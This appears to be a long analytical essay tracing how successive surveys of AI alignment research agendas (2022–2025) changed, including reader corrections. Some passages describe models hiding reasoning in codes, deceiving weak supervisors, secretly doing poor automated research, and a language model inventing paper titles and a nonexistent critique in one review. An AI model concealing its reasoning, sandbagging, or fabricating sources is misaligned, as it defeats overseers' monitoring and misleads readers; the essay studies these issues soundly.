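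These late additions contain some of the map's least confident opinions. Larsen gave no verdict on Bowman's lab and hadn't read the causality work in depth. One commenter thought academics shouldn't have to explain work they had already published. Another participant replied that such papers were easy to summarize, but that it was hard to work out why their authors thought the work would help prevent a catastrophe.

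Rohin Shah's correction about DeepMind had the largest effect. In the first version of the map, Larsen admitted knowing little about DeepMind's technical alignment work. Shah, who worked there, replied with about a dozen lines of work, from eliciting latent knowledge to safer reinforcement learning, and explained that the company had no single agenda. Larsen hadn't known about most of this work. A second DeepMind researcher put the alignment teams at 20–25 people. Larsen and Lifland rewrote the entry and now describe the technical work as promising. No other correction came as close to changing a verdict, though what it replaced was more an admission of ignorance than a considered opinion.

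Thomas Woodside, who had recently left a full-time job at CAIS, thought the map described the organization fairly well but suggested several changes. Larsen slightly rewrote the entry, which now refers readers to Woodside's comment for more detail on CAIS's reasoning.

Jesse Clifton, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected that "foundational game theory research" was not an accurate summary of what it did. Larsen added a sentence about its other work, on coordination between AI systems like today's, on malevolent actors and on forecasting. But the map's summary table still has the phrase Clifton objected to, and Larsen's verdict did not change and still covers only the theoretical research. Another reader challenged the verdict itself, in which Larsen judged vast future suffering too unlikely, compared with existential risk from AI, to be worth prioritizing. The reader pointed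 out that something 70 times less likely could still matter more if it was several orders of magnitude worse, and the map contains no answer to this.

The entry on Truthful AI, a project to stop models from making false statements, has the same problem. One of its leaders explained that the project was meant to help society deal with hard problems in general, not to solve the hard part of alignment. Larsen added this explanation but kept the objection that deception by a powerful AI is the root problem and has to be fixed first. Someone also questioned Lifland's estimate for Ought, asking whether every alignment group didn't need to influence whoever builds AGI, but Lifland left the three probabilities unchanged.

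FAR's entry relied most on the organization's own words. Gleave, then a member of its board, described its plan to find promising ideas that only one to three people were pursuing and give them engineers. Larsen and Lifland copied this description into the map and credited it to Gleave. Lifland then added the opinion that new agendas with room to grow seemed great in theory, but that the usefulness of FAR's actual projects was hard to evaluate. This is a good division of labor because an organization knows its own work best but has the least reason to explain why it might fail.

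The map's last edit was in October 2022, about six weeks after publication. Readers were still asking for an update almost two years later.

### Corrections to the yearly reviews

The yearly reviews also ask readers to report errors, and often correct small ones quickly. Altair asked the 2024 reviewers to change the target case from worst case to pessimistic, put the headcount at two, add a colleague and remove one of the problem tags. They made these changes, and in place of the tags the entry now has Altair's explanation that the project is meant to help people understand the problems, not to solve them directly. The entry didn't include a verdict, so the changes didn't affect one.

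Other errors lasted longer. The 2023 edition listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of David Dalrymple's plan for guaranteed-safe AI. A reader pointed out that Soares was only summarizing the plan and had explicitly said so. The 2024 edition listed the comment as a critique again, and the reader posted the same correction. A writer named Dearnaley told the 2023 reviewers that a post they had listed as a critique of "mild optimization" (building AI that settles for good enough instead of maximizing) was about something broader. Dearnaley is still the only critic listed for that agenda in 2024.

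Both errors probably survived because the 2024 team started from the previous year's list. Reusing the list saves a lot of work, but a mistake can carry over into the next edition even after someone has corrected it in the comments. Funding figures had similar problems. One researcher wrote that the 2023 review credited their project with $68,000, when they had received no grant.

People mostly correct errors that affect them. A researcher will notice a wrong headcount or an unfair summary of their own work, but few have a reason to report that their agenda is missing a critique. One reader of the 2023 edition expected later updates to be less reliable because the list was now "subject to optimization pressure", presumably meaning that people would try to influence how they appeared in it. The comments show little sign of bad faith, and Altair even asked for a less ambitious label. But the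 reviewers depend on volunteers for corrections, and these volunteers know much more about their own plans than about the plans' flaws.

### The critique that didn't exist

The worst known error is in the 2025 edition's entry for AE Studio, a consultancy that funds its own alignment research. Its agenda, "Neglected Approaches", is to find and test promising ideas that others have overlooked. A commenter from the company reported that all three of the outputs listed had invented titles, although the links went to real work:

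- *Learning Representations of Alignment*
- *Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions*
- *Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment*

The company's actual papers from that period covered different subjects: making a model represent itself and others similarly, a mechanics-inspired mathematical analysis of language models, and models' reports of subjective experience.

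The entry also listed one critique, *The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage*, which didn't exist at all. Its LessWrong address contained the words "slug" and "example-critique", which look like template placeholders. The commenter concluded that a language model had made up all four titles and that nobody had caught it in review, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

Another reader asked how much of the review AI had written. A member of the team replied that they had written it entirely themselves and pointed to their account of how they used language models. According to that account, Arb Research used models to sort links, extract details such as titles, and do the final formatting, and "closely watched and reviewed" the results.

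The reply and the errors are compatible if people wrote the prose and a model filled in some of the lists. A model asked to title a link it hasn't opened may well produce a plausible title. The fake critique is harder to explain this way, because no real page existed. The 2024 entry for AE Studio had "not found" in the same field, so the model may have received a form with a space for critiques and filled it in when it should have left it blank.

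Nobody can have checked this entry closely, because opening the critique's link would have exposed the problem. A simple program could also have compared every listed title with the title of the linked page. The commenter supplied the correct titles, which made the entry easy to repair but doesn't help with errors elsewhere. Four bad items out of about 800 links would be a tiny error rate if they were the only ones, but they came to light because someone at AE Studio knew the company's own papers. A single invented title among the 57 outputs for red-teaming, or one fake critique in a list of eight, would be much easier to miss.

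### What readers thought of the surveys

Readers have mostly been enthusiastic. LessWrong holds an annual vote on which older posts have held up best, and the vote on posts from 2022 included that year's map. One assessment called it well executed and noted that people often sent it to newcomers. A reviewer of the 2023 edition kept returning to it to recall what different organizations were working on. A researcher who had been away from alignment for six months found it useful for choosing a new project.

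This is good evidence that people use the surveys to learn what the field contains, but much weaker evidence that the entries are accurate. Newcomers are the readers least able to spot a mistake, and the specialists who could spot one usually comment on the entry about their own work.

One comment on the 2023 edition proposed a strongly opinionated survey, which would choose a single view of the field and describe every agenda by the assumptions it depends on. The commenter thought the field had plenty of viewpoints but too little convergence, and that it was often unclear whether two researchers who seemed to disagree were talking about the same thing. The commenter accepted that the survey's authors would have to understand every agenda deeply and would inevitably cover some much better than others. Another reader replied that deep and shallow reviews serve very different purposes, so the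 existence of one was no reason not to write the other.

The 2022 map is the closest anyone has come to this, though Larsen's premises are in an appendix rather than in every entry. A reader of the map had asked for something more balanced, with the best arguments for and against each approach and the most realistic outcome. The yearly reviews give part of the argument for each approach in their theories of change. For the argument against, they mostly give names and links, so the reader has to open each link to learn what the objection is and whether anybody has answered it.

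The main obstacle is probably time. At two hours per entry, 70 agendas take 140 hours. If understanding an agenda well enough to judge the arguments about it took a week of full-time work, the same list would take 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half for one person. By then, many of the entries would be out of date. Arb Research's team told a commenter that they were considering updating their review continuously instead of once a year. That would let them fix errors like the ones in the AE Studio entry sooner, but somebody would still have to write critiques of the 22 agendas in the 2024 list that had none to link to.

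## How the entries on training, oversight and interpretability changed

All five agendas in this table deal with the kind of model that companies train today. The first two surveys gave no target cases. The 2024 label "optimistic" and the 2025 label "average" are the same category, so the table uses "average" for both.

| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Main cause of the 2025 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
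| Interpretability | Part of the rows for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood | 6 entries; largest "80?" FTEs, 7 critiques | 7 entries; largest 100+ FTEs, pessimistic, 7 critiques | 14 entries; largest 100–200 FTEs, worst case, 8 critiques | New format, and new evidence about sparse coding |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | About one person's summer project | "?" FTEs, 1 critique | 1 FTE, pessimistic, 1 critique | 10–100 FTEs, no target case, 4 critiques | A new kind of model, and new evidence |
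| Iterative alignment | Part of the rows for Anthropic and OpenAI | About 1,000 FTEs, 3 critiques | 1,000+ FTEs, average, 6 critiques | 6 entries; over 500 FTEs, average, 8 critiques | Relabeling |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No entry | No entry | 10–50 FTEs, average, 1 critique | 2–20 FTEs, no target case, 2 critiques | Relabeling and staff moves |
| Automated alignment research | Part of the rows for OpenAI and Conjecture | Part of the entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team | 10–50 FTEs, average, 7 critiques | No entry | New format |

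Chain-of-thought monitoring is the only one of the five that clearly changed as much as the table suggests.

### Separating growth in research from growth in the reviews

Raw counts of papers can't show which agendas grew, because Arb Research included about 800 links in 2025 and the 2024 review had about 300. An agenda's share of the links is a fairer measure:

| | Outputs in 2024 | Share of links | Outputs in 2025 | Share of links |
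|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 17 | 5.7% | 44 | 5.5% |
| Iterative alignment | 16 | 5.3% | 43 | 5.4% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 1 | 0.3% | 17 | 2.1% |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 5 | 1.7% | 4 | 0.5% |
| All white-box methods | about 75 | 25% | 202 | 25% |

The lists for sparse coding and iterative alignment more than doubled in length, but each agenda's share of the total stayed almost the same, so both grew about as fast as the whole field. Arb Research estimates that the field grew by around 20%, far less than the increase in the raw counts.

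The totals are approximate and some papers are counted more than once, so small differences in share aren't meaningful. The lists for weak-to-strong generalization differ in length by only one paper, and its share fell mainly because the other lists got longer overall.

The papers and researchers listed under an agenda also help explain why its entry changed. If an agenda shrinks while its researchers appear under another heading, the reviewers have probably changed how they divide the agendas. A change in the description of the method may mean that researchers learned something.

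The critiques are less useful for this. None of those listed for these agendas in 2024 reappears in 2025. In interpretability, the 2024 team kept all seven of the previous year's critiques, and Arb Research then replaced them with eight others. Arb Research ran a new search and mostly covered a single year, so the replacement doesn't mean that anyone had answered the first seven.

### Interpretability

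In 2022, Larsen and Lifland described Anthropic's interpretability work as an attempt to decompile a network, as a programmer might turn machine code back into readable code. Redwood Research wanted to completely understand a few behaviors in fairly small models. Conjecture thought such methods were too low-level, because people can't tell whether an AI is trying to kill them from knowing what one neuron does. The three organizations had at most about 70 research and technical staff, many of whom worked on other things.

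A year later, Leech estimated that "80?" people were working on ambitious mechanistic interpretability alone and thought, with low confidence, that the area probably had enough people. This figure included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose interpretability work the 2022 map didn't mention, so some of the increase comes from better coverage. Some is probably real growth, since interpretability had become an easy way into the field, with many ready-made projects.

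The stated aim changed as well. Leech described a plan to find circuits for everything automatically, build a causal graph of the whole model, and then delete or edit any model that would do bad things. According to the 2024 review, most such agendas "are not seeking a full circuit-level reconstruction" and aim only for models of the network principled enough to root out deception. Researchers may have scaled back their goals, or Leech's first description may have fitted only the most ambitious of them.

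The entry on "reverse engineering" changed because the reviewers started using the name for existing work, not because anyone had revived an abandoned method. The 2023 edition had a short note under that name, which said it was unclear whether anyone was still pursuing it. A researcher who had trained with Neel Nanda replied that three of the group's four recent outputs were reverse engineering. In 2025, Arb Research had an entry called "reverse engineering" with 100–200 FTEs, more than any other interpretability entry.

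The increase from 7 entries to 14 between 2024 and 2025 also came mostly from reclassification. The new white-box section took in activation engineering, which the 2024 team had listed as a way to control models, along with methods for detecting lies and research on how structure forms during training. The 2024 review had about 13 entries on these subjects, including interpretability. Some of them each covered a single organization, such as the start-up Leap or the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. In 2025, Arb Research dropped these entries and sorted the work by method.

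The headcounts for the 14 entries add up to roughly 380 to 930 people, but this total counts many people several times. Nanda appears in five entries. Two entries, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs.

Eliciting latent knowledge, which Larsen rated very highly, also reappears under a slightly different name. The 2022 map listed three researchers working on it at the Alignment Research Center. The 2025 review has an entry for "extracting latent knowledge", with 20–40 FTEs and a worst-case target. It covers attempts to read what a model knows from its internal activity, such as experiments with models that conceal information. The center's own later work is listed under theory, so the higher headcount doesn't simply reflect growth in the original project.

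### Sparse coding and the pragmatic alternative

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The 2022 map mentions an attempt by Anthropic to solve this by changing the network's design so that each neuron would represent only one thing. Sparse coding leaves the network alone. At some point in the model, its activity is a list of thousands of numbers, **a**. Researchers train a second, smaller program, called a sparse autoencoder, to find a large set of directions **d**₁, **d**₂, … such that

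**a** ≈ c₁**d**₁ + c₂**d**₂ + …,

with nearly all the coefficients c equal to zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which inputs make a particular coefficient large and try to name the concept, or "feature", that it stands for. If one feature reliably stood for deception, a monitor could watch its coefficient.

In 2023, sparse coding was one of several results under ambitious interpretability. By 2024 it had its own entry, with an estimated 10–50 FTEs working on it and large releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Arb Research raised the estimate to 50–100 FTEs in 2025, even though Google DeepMind had made the method a lower priority that year.

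Some of the 44 outputs listed in 2025 criticize the method, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Another, on how two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, is listed as both an output and a critique. If the features depend on the training run, they may not be the model's own basic units.

The title of another critique states that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized networks. These networks haven't learned anything, so if the method finds sensible-looking features in them too, finding such features in a trained model is weak evidence about what that model has learned.

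The names in the entry suggest that researchers did move away from sparse coding. The 2024 review named Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, all of whom Arb Research list at Google DeepMind. None of the three is named under sparse coding in 2025. Nanda appears instead under lie detectors, model diffing and pragmatic interpretability, among others, and Rajamanoharan under extracting latent knowledge. The move wasn't complete, since Nanda is an author of at least two of the 44 outputs. Still, the headcount alone would suggest that sparse coding had gained people, even though a leading team had just turned away from it.

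Changes in an entry's target case are a less reliable sign of a response to evidence than changes in its name. They look more like different reviewers making different guesses. The entry that proposes breaking a model's activity into basic components and using them to identify deception went from pessimistic to average after bad results, but its theory of change stayed almost word for word the same. Activation engineering also went from pessimistic to average and lost four of its five problem tags, with its theory of change nearly unchanged. Research on how structure forms during training moved in the opposite direction, to worst case.

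Of the new entries, pragmatic interpretability seems to follow most directly from the disappointment. Arb Research describe it as "directly tackling concrete, safety-critical problems" with lightweight tools, instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect behavior such as lying. Probes can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

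Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is one of the entry's three outputs, and Arb Research also list it as a critique of reverse engineering. This is stronger evidence of a real change than a new heading, because the critics now include one of the main teams that had been doing interpretability.

The tools aren't new, though. Leech had already listed "coup probes" in 2023, and had also listed starting from high-level concepts as a fallback if understanding a model from the ground up proved too hard. The ten names under pragmatic interpretability also look as if someone copied them from "other interpretability", or the reverse. They include the philosopher David Chalmers, whose only listed paper is under "other interpretability" and is about attributing beliefs and similar attitudes to AI. The estimate of 30–60 FTEs therefore doesn't show how many researchers changed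 their approach.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

The 2022 version was Tamera Lanham's summer project on getting an AI to reason in language that an overseer could check. According to Larsen and Lifland, it needed a model that doesn't hide its real reasoning in a code, and an overseer that is itself safe and can recognize bad reasoning.

Larsen saw two opposing pressures on the first requirement. English isn't the most efficient language to reason in, so rewarding a model for good results could push its reasoning toward something people can't read. Training it to predict human text should pull it back toward ordinary English. The map also briefly covered a related MIRI project, a collection of stories whose characters think out loud, meant to teach models to do the same. Larsen commented only that it seemed "reasonable enough".

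Larsen was more interested in Lanham's idea, but thought that catching deception would be only a small part of the job. Developers would then have to train the model to stop deceiving, and each case they caught would give them only a little information for that training. John Wentworth objected that an AI could do enormous harm without any bad intentions for an overseer to find. It might wipe people out as a side effect of using the Earth for something else.

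By the following year, Lanham's project had become an entry for Anthropic. Leech gave its size as "?" and listed two outputs, both on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Leech's description included the instruction to "Give negative reward for dangerous-seeming reasoning" or get rid of models that engage in it.

Later entries warn against punishing a model for writing down a bad plan. The model may stop planning, but it may also just stop writing the plan down. That would be worse than doing nothing, because the model would still misbehave and the developers would lose their evidence. The 2024 review advises keeping the chain of thought "unoptimised and informative", so that people can use it to catch misalignment.

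That advice came from a one-person entry for Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo proposes using one model, the "shoggoth", to do the reasoning and another, the "face", to write the answer that users see. Developers train only the face to produce answers that raters like, so training doesn't reward the shoggoth for making its reasoning look innocent. Another program rewords the reasoning before the face receives it, which should destroy any message hidden in the choice of words.

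The 2024 team had moved Anthropic's entry to the list of agendas with no public output that year, which could have led readers to conclude that the approach was fading. But the review came out a few months after the first "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The editorial noted that models now had at least partly faithful chains of thought and warned that this might not last.

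Most of what happened next was due to the new models, which let people try reading a model's reasoning on widely used products. Before then, it had been an idea for how future AI might work. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10–100 full-time equivalents were working on it and listed 17 outputs. Their theory of change depends on the reasoning "not becoming obfuscated under optimization pressure", so by then the reversal since 2023 was complete. One of the outputs, from OpenAI, has "the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" in its title.

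The growth is a little smaller than it looks. Two of the 17 outputs seem to be a paper and a post about the same work. The 2024 estimate of one FTE covered only Kokotajlo's proposal, and the review listed related papers elsewhere, including one on models that collude through hidden messages. But the low end of the 2025 range is still ten times the 2024 estimate, and the agenda's share of all links rose about sixfold. AI control, which often relies on this kind of monitor, also grew over these years.

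The objections also became more concrete, shifting from predictions in 2022 about what training might do to studies of what models write. The four critiques listed in 2025 include findings that reasoning models don't always state what influenced their answers and sometimes write unreadable reasoning. Arb Research count one of these, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as both an output and a critique. Hidden codes, one of the main worries in 2022, now have a small entry of their own under evals. The only critique listed there is that they are irrelevant, since the written reasoning is already unfaithful without them.

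### Iterative alignment

The one-sentence description of this agenda changed less than any other in the surveys. Leech defined it in 2023 as "nudging base models by optimising their output", and the next two editions kept these words. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training on how to behave.

The name was less stable. Leech preferred "blind output alignment" but used "prosaic alignment" because it was well established. The 2024 team dropped that name and said in a footnote to their review that it rested on a misreading. It came from a post by Paul Christiano about aligning prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with roughly existing methods, not about a prosaic way of aligning AGI.

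The estimated number of people working on iterative alignment was about 1,000 in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. The number may not have fallen between 2024 and 2025, since both estimates would be true if 1,200 people worked on it in each year. Arb Research also qualify their figure with "in some sense".

The qualification is reasonable because it is unclear whom to count. The estimates cover the teams that train models after the base stage, and most people on those teams probably see their job as making a good product. For comparison, Arb Research put the safety team at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. Even a safety team's headcount can mislead, since the 2024 review put OpenAI's safety systems team at 80 people but noted that many of them worked on blocking bad words and copyright violations.

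Some of the work also moved to new headings. *Deliberative Alignment*, an OpenAI paper on teaching models to reason about written safety rules, was listed under iterative alignment in 2024 and under "model specs and constitutions" a year later. A paper on what human values are moved to the section on multiple agents. Arb Research created separate entries for synthetic training data (50–150 FTEs) and for the quality of human ratings (20–50 FTEs), both of which overlap with ordinary training on feedback. If the earlier estimates included these people, up to 200 of them were reclassified without changing jobs.

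So the numbers aren't evidence that the agenda shrank, but besides the change in definition, more of the work now seems to be about deception. Leech's example of a big advance in 2023 was direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It takes less compute than the existing method but doesn't address whether the model might be hiding anything. The 2024 entry listed 16 outputs, and only one, Kokotajlo's proposal, was clearly about deception. The 2025 entry for training after the base stage also lists 16, but at least four are about deception or hidden goals, including one on teaching models to confess and one on using lie detectors in training.

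The title of the lie-detector paper states that this training can induce "honesty or evasion". Punishing a model for its written reasoning has the same problem. Some researchers in iterative alignment had evidently stopped taking for granted its weakest assumption, that models can't deceive people, and had begun to work on it. The reviewers' theory of change, printed above these researchers' papers, still relied on that assumption.

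### Weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise AI more capable than they are, so research on weak-to-strong generalization uses a weak model in place of the people. Researchers have the weak model label examples, making some mistakes, and then train a stronger model on those labels. A strong model that only copies its supervisor will repeat the mistakes, but one that does better has presumably used the labels to work out the task and then relied on what it already knew.

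Most of the early work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and needed a way to supervise it. Both agendas were prominent mainly because of the team, so its end looks like an obvious explanation for how their entries changed.

The 2024 review estimated 10–50 FTEs for each agenda, although OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team before the review came out. The reviewers put only "the name" of the team in their graveyard. A reader objected that, according to press coverage, the whole team was gone, including its leaders Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and that Leike had accused OpenAI of not providing the computing power it had promised. One of the reviewers replied that the work continued in OpenAI's alignment science group and elsewhere, and the reader agreed that the agenda itself was still active.

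Arb Research lowered the estimate for weak-to-strong generalization to 2–20 FTEs the following year. Both ranges include 15, so the number of FTEs may not have changed. The theory of change is nearly the same, with an added step about using weak supervision to keep stronger systems aligned.

The list of names shrank from eight to three, and only Nora Belrose is on both lists. Some of the people dropped were still working in the field. Rohin Shah, Zachary Kenton and János Kramár were still at Google DeepMind, and Leike was leading a team at Anthropic called Scalable Alignment. Arb Research list Leike under iterative alignment, along with a paper on weak-to-strong generalization across several capabilities, which is in the entry on using existing models to align later ones.

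Tracking people through the lists is imperfect because some papers are credited inconsistently. Arb Research credit one paper, on getting a model to perform well without human labels, to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in one entry and to Haotian Jiang and colleagues in another, and a paper on inoculation prompting has the same problem. Still, staff moves and refiling explain the lower estimate at least as well as a loss of interest does, and neither of the two listed critiques reports that the method had stopped working. One warns that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor where the supervisor can't check, which was the main worry from the start.

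In 2022, Larsen and Lifland thought that two questions explained much of the difference between alignment approaches: how hard alignment is, and whether to automate alignment research or do it directly. A year later, Leech wrote that the big companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, a bet that would fail if AI capabilities jumped suddenly. The 2024 entry on automated alignment research, which had seven critiques but only one output, described the aim as being ready to align a human-level automated researcher.

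The 2025 review had no entry for automating alignment research, though there was more work on it than before. At least seven of that year's listed outputs are about automating safety research or the risks of doing so, and Arb Research spread them over more than half a dozen entries. One is a case study on interpretability, another is about whether automated researchers could secretly do poor work, and a third describes AI agents that audit other models. Google DeepMind had a team for automated alignment research. Jacques Thibodeau, whom the 2024 review had named under this agenda, co-wrote a paper on what researchers could already automate and was running Coordinal Research.

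The seven critiques disappeared along with the entry. The most relevant new critique, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is listed under weak-to-strong generalization, where someone looking for objections to automated research is unlikely to find it.

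## How the entries on theory and discontinued agendas changed

The theoretical agendas changed less between editions than the ones that study today's models. In 2023, after five years of complete turnover, Leech guessed that a couple of the field's current agendas would still be around in 2028. All five agendas below go back to 2022 or earlier, and people were still working on each of them in 2025:

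| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | 2 named researchers | No entry | Graveyard | Live, in two entries |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Part of MIRI's row | 2 FTEs | 3 FTEs | 3 FTEs |
| Natural abstractions | About 2 people | "2?" FTEs | 1–10 FTEs | 1–10 FTEs |
| Brain-like AGI safety | About 4 people | 1 FTE | 1 FTE | 1–5 FTEs |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, later heuristic explanations | 3 people | No estimate | 1–10 FTEs | 1–10 FTEs |

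### Agent foundations

Standard decision theory treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. This is true of a chess program, because nothing on the board can read or rewrite the program. An advanced AI would be part of the world, so people or other AIs could copy it, predict it or change its code, and it could change its own. MIRI's theorists tried to define agency and good decisions for such a system. Larsen and Lifland singled out Cartesian frames as a big advance. A Cartesian frame describes a situation as a grid, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possible states as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. The theory studies how different ways of dividing the same world into agent and environment relate to each other.

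The 2023 review had no entry for this work. The 2024 reviewers put "MIRI Agent Foundations" in the graveyard and noted that some of its researchers were continuing elsewhere. A year later, Arb Research listed agent foundations as live, with ten outputs and eight names. Five of the eight came from Alex Altair's separate project. The first name was Abram Demski, one of the two researchers in the 2022 map. Demski was also the only person named under "tiling agents", a new entry about AI that modifies itself or builds a successor. Such an AI needs good reason to trust that the next version will keep its goals, even if it can't follow all of the next version's reasoning.

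Therefore, only a team at one employer ended in 2024. Arb Research's review closes with Demski's description of research partners who drifted apart over a decade and then, one spring, seemed to be converging on the same problems. This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that the agenda wasn't abandoned.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that covers both humans and the AI that people would want to build. The usual way to show that an agent learns is to bound its "regret", the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than time, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

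In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent then picks the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

maximize over π: the minimum, over all μ in H, of the expected reward under μ and π.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. It would value a ticket that pays $10 on heads at $4, the expected payoff in the worst case, where the chance of heads is 40%.

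The 2022 map describes how this could become an alignment plan called PreDCA. An extension of the theory is meant to identify which programs the universe is running, based on whether the physical world would be different if a program's output were different. An AI could use this to find the agents that existed before it, discard any that are very powerful or unlike humans, work out what the others want, and adopt a combination of their goals. Nobody would have to write those goals down or rate the AI's answers, which helps explain the worst-case label the agenda received in 2024.

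Larsen pointed out that the theory requires the AI to value a world at least as highly when more programs are running in it, even if those programs include experiences of suffering. Nobody had yet proven, either, that PreDCA would give a trained system the right goals. None of the later entries mentions PreDCA, so it's unclear from them whether Kosoy solved these problems or moved on to other work.

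The group stays small and stable across the yearly entries. Every entry gives the same theory of change, which is to fix formal epistemology first, and the same sole critic, David Matolcsi. The main change is in the funders, which included MIRI and some small grant programs in 2023 and, by 2025, included two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research agency ARIA. Arb Research also list papers by two people outside the named team of three, though one of the six outputs is just the page that collects LessWrong posts on the subject.

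### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth observes that people in very different societies use much the same concepts, such as "tree" and "person". According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to learn these concepts. If so, developers could refer to people in an AI's instructions without defining exactly what a person is.

Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to make this precise with "natural latents". For example, a biased coin's bias sums up ten thousand flips well for two reasons. Once someone knows the bias, no flip gives any further information about the others, and anyone can estimate the bias accurately from any large batch of flips. Two learners who saw different batches would therefore arrive at the same quantity. Larsen's main doubt was that an AGI's training environment might look very different from the one people learn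 in, so the AGI and people might not arrive at the same concepts.

The agenda's theory of change appears to have been rewritten every year. In 2023 it was to test the hypothesis and, if it held, to stop worrying about whether an AGI would know what people mean by love. In 2024 it was to find all the abstractions in a computation, translate them into human language, identify the one for deception, and intervene when a model uses it. Leech had printed nearly the same words in 2023 under "causal abstractions", an entry that listed other researchers. The 2024 team seem to have moved the text from one agenda to the other, so it isn't evidence that Wentworth changed plans. The 2025 version emphasizes "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of an AI that works like a statement of its goals and replacing it with the user's values. The 2022 map had already mentioned that idea.

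The research itself did develop. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 output, describes a weakness in the agenda's central concept. The 2025 list includes work by outsiders on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different AI models converge on similar internal representations. This work is useful but only partial evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, because models could agree with one another and still not share human concepts.

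### Brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to learn roughly as the brain does, with one part learning about the world and another supplying rewards. Some of the circuits behind those rewards in humans are innate, and they somehow lead most people to care about their friends. This is hard to explain, because genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain cells will come to represent a particular friend. Byrnes wants to work out how the innate circuits produce this caring and adapt some of them for AI.

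Larsen doubted that AGI would be brain-like, and no progress by Byrnes could settle that question, because it depends on which kind of AI people will build.

The count fell from four people to one between 2022 and 2023 only because the map had included three other researchers with related projects. Leech and "Stag" first described this work in *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023), a companion post for material cut from the main review. They grouped it with ideas such as getting alignment data from brain recordings and remarked that the area seemed to need a billion dollars. A commenter, evidently Byrnes, denied ever having done any research remotely like that. The main review then got a proper entry on the work, and the theory of change in that entry stayed almost the same through 2025.

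The 2025 estimate of 1–5 FTEs may reflect a heading that covers more work, more than it reflects a bigger team. The outputs now include work by Seth Herd, Eli Sennesh and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Stuhlmüller's *Against RL* is included even though the agenda is about AI that learns by reinforcement learning (RL).

### From latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center's original project was the reporter for eliciting latent knowledge. By 2023 its theorists were working on a more basic formal account of what it means to explain a neural network's behavior. Leech recorded their output that year as "Nothing public".

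An example shows the connection with the original problem. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its cameras show the diamond in place. Normally they show this because the diamond is there, but they would show the same thing if a thief had put a photograph in front of the lens. If researchers had an explanation of why the AI normally predicts that picture, they could check whether it still applied. The system raises an alarm when the AI predicts the usual picture for an unusual reason. This method, called "mechanistic anomaly detection", doesn't need a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into words.

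Explanations could also help with failures too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten billion, a million random tests have about a 0.01% chance of finding it. Someone who understood the network well enough might estimate the failure rate directly. Arb Research describe the 2025 goal as making predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. This goal is much more modest than a full reporter, but success is much easier to verify.

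The project has also attracted interest from outside the center. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson co-authored a 2025 paper on one of its central conjectures, which is roughly that if a network has a property too striking to be a coincidence, the property has an explanation that a computer can check efficiently. The strongest objections came from Matolcsi, Kosoy's critic, who was on the center's own list of names in 2024. The 2025 entry lists Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* both as an output and as the only critique of the agenda.

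### Worst-case labels and small teams

The evidence supports only part of the trade-off these histories suggest, in which agendas that aim at the hardest version of alignment have few people and little hope of finishing in time.

Most theoretical teams are small, whatever level of difficulty their work is meant for. Of the 14 entries under theory in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, 12 had at most ten people. Six of the 14 were labeled worst case, six pessimistic and two optimistic, and the pessimistic and optimistic entries were mostly just as small as the worst-case ones. In 2025, Arb Research also gave the worst-case label to some large agendas, such as reverse engineering, with 100–200 FTEs, and tests for deception, with 30–80.

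Larsen raised doubts about timing only for agent foundations and infra-Bayesianism, so these doubts were also narrower than the pattern implies. Larsen was enthusiastic about eliciting latent knowledge and thought natural abstractions were promising. The yearly reviewers did not forecast timing, so they offer no later judgment to compare with Larsen's.

A bigger team might not be faster either, if the work needs the serial thought that Larsen described. If more people would help, adding them would cost little by the field's standards. In 2024, the announced funding for 2023–24 was $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda and $60,000 for Altair's. The reviews don't help a donor judge whether a bigger team would speed up the work.

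### What gets an agenda into the graveyard

The three graveyard lists contain quite different things:

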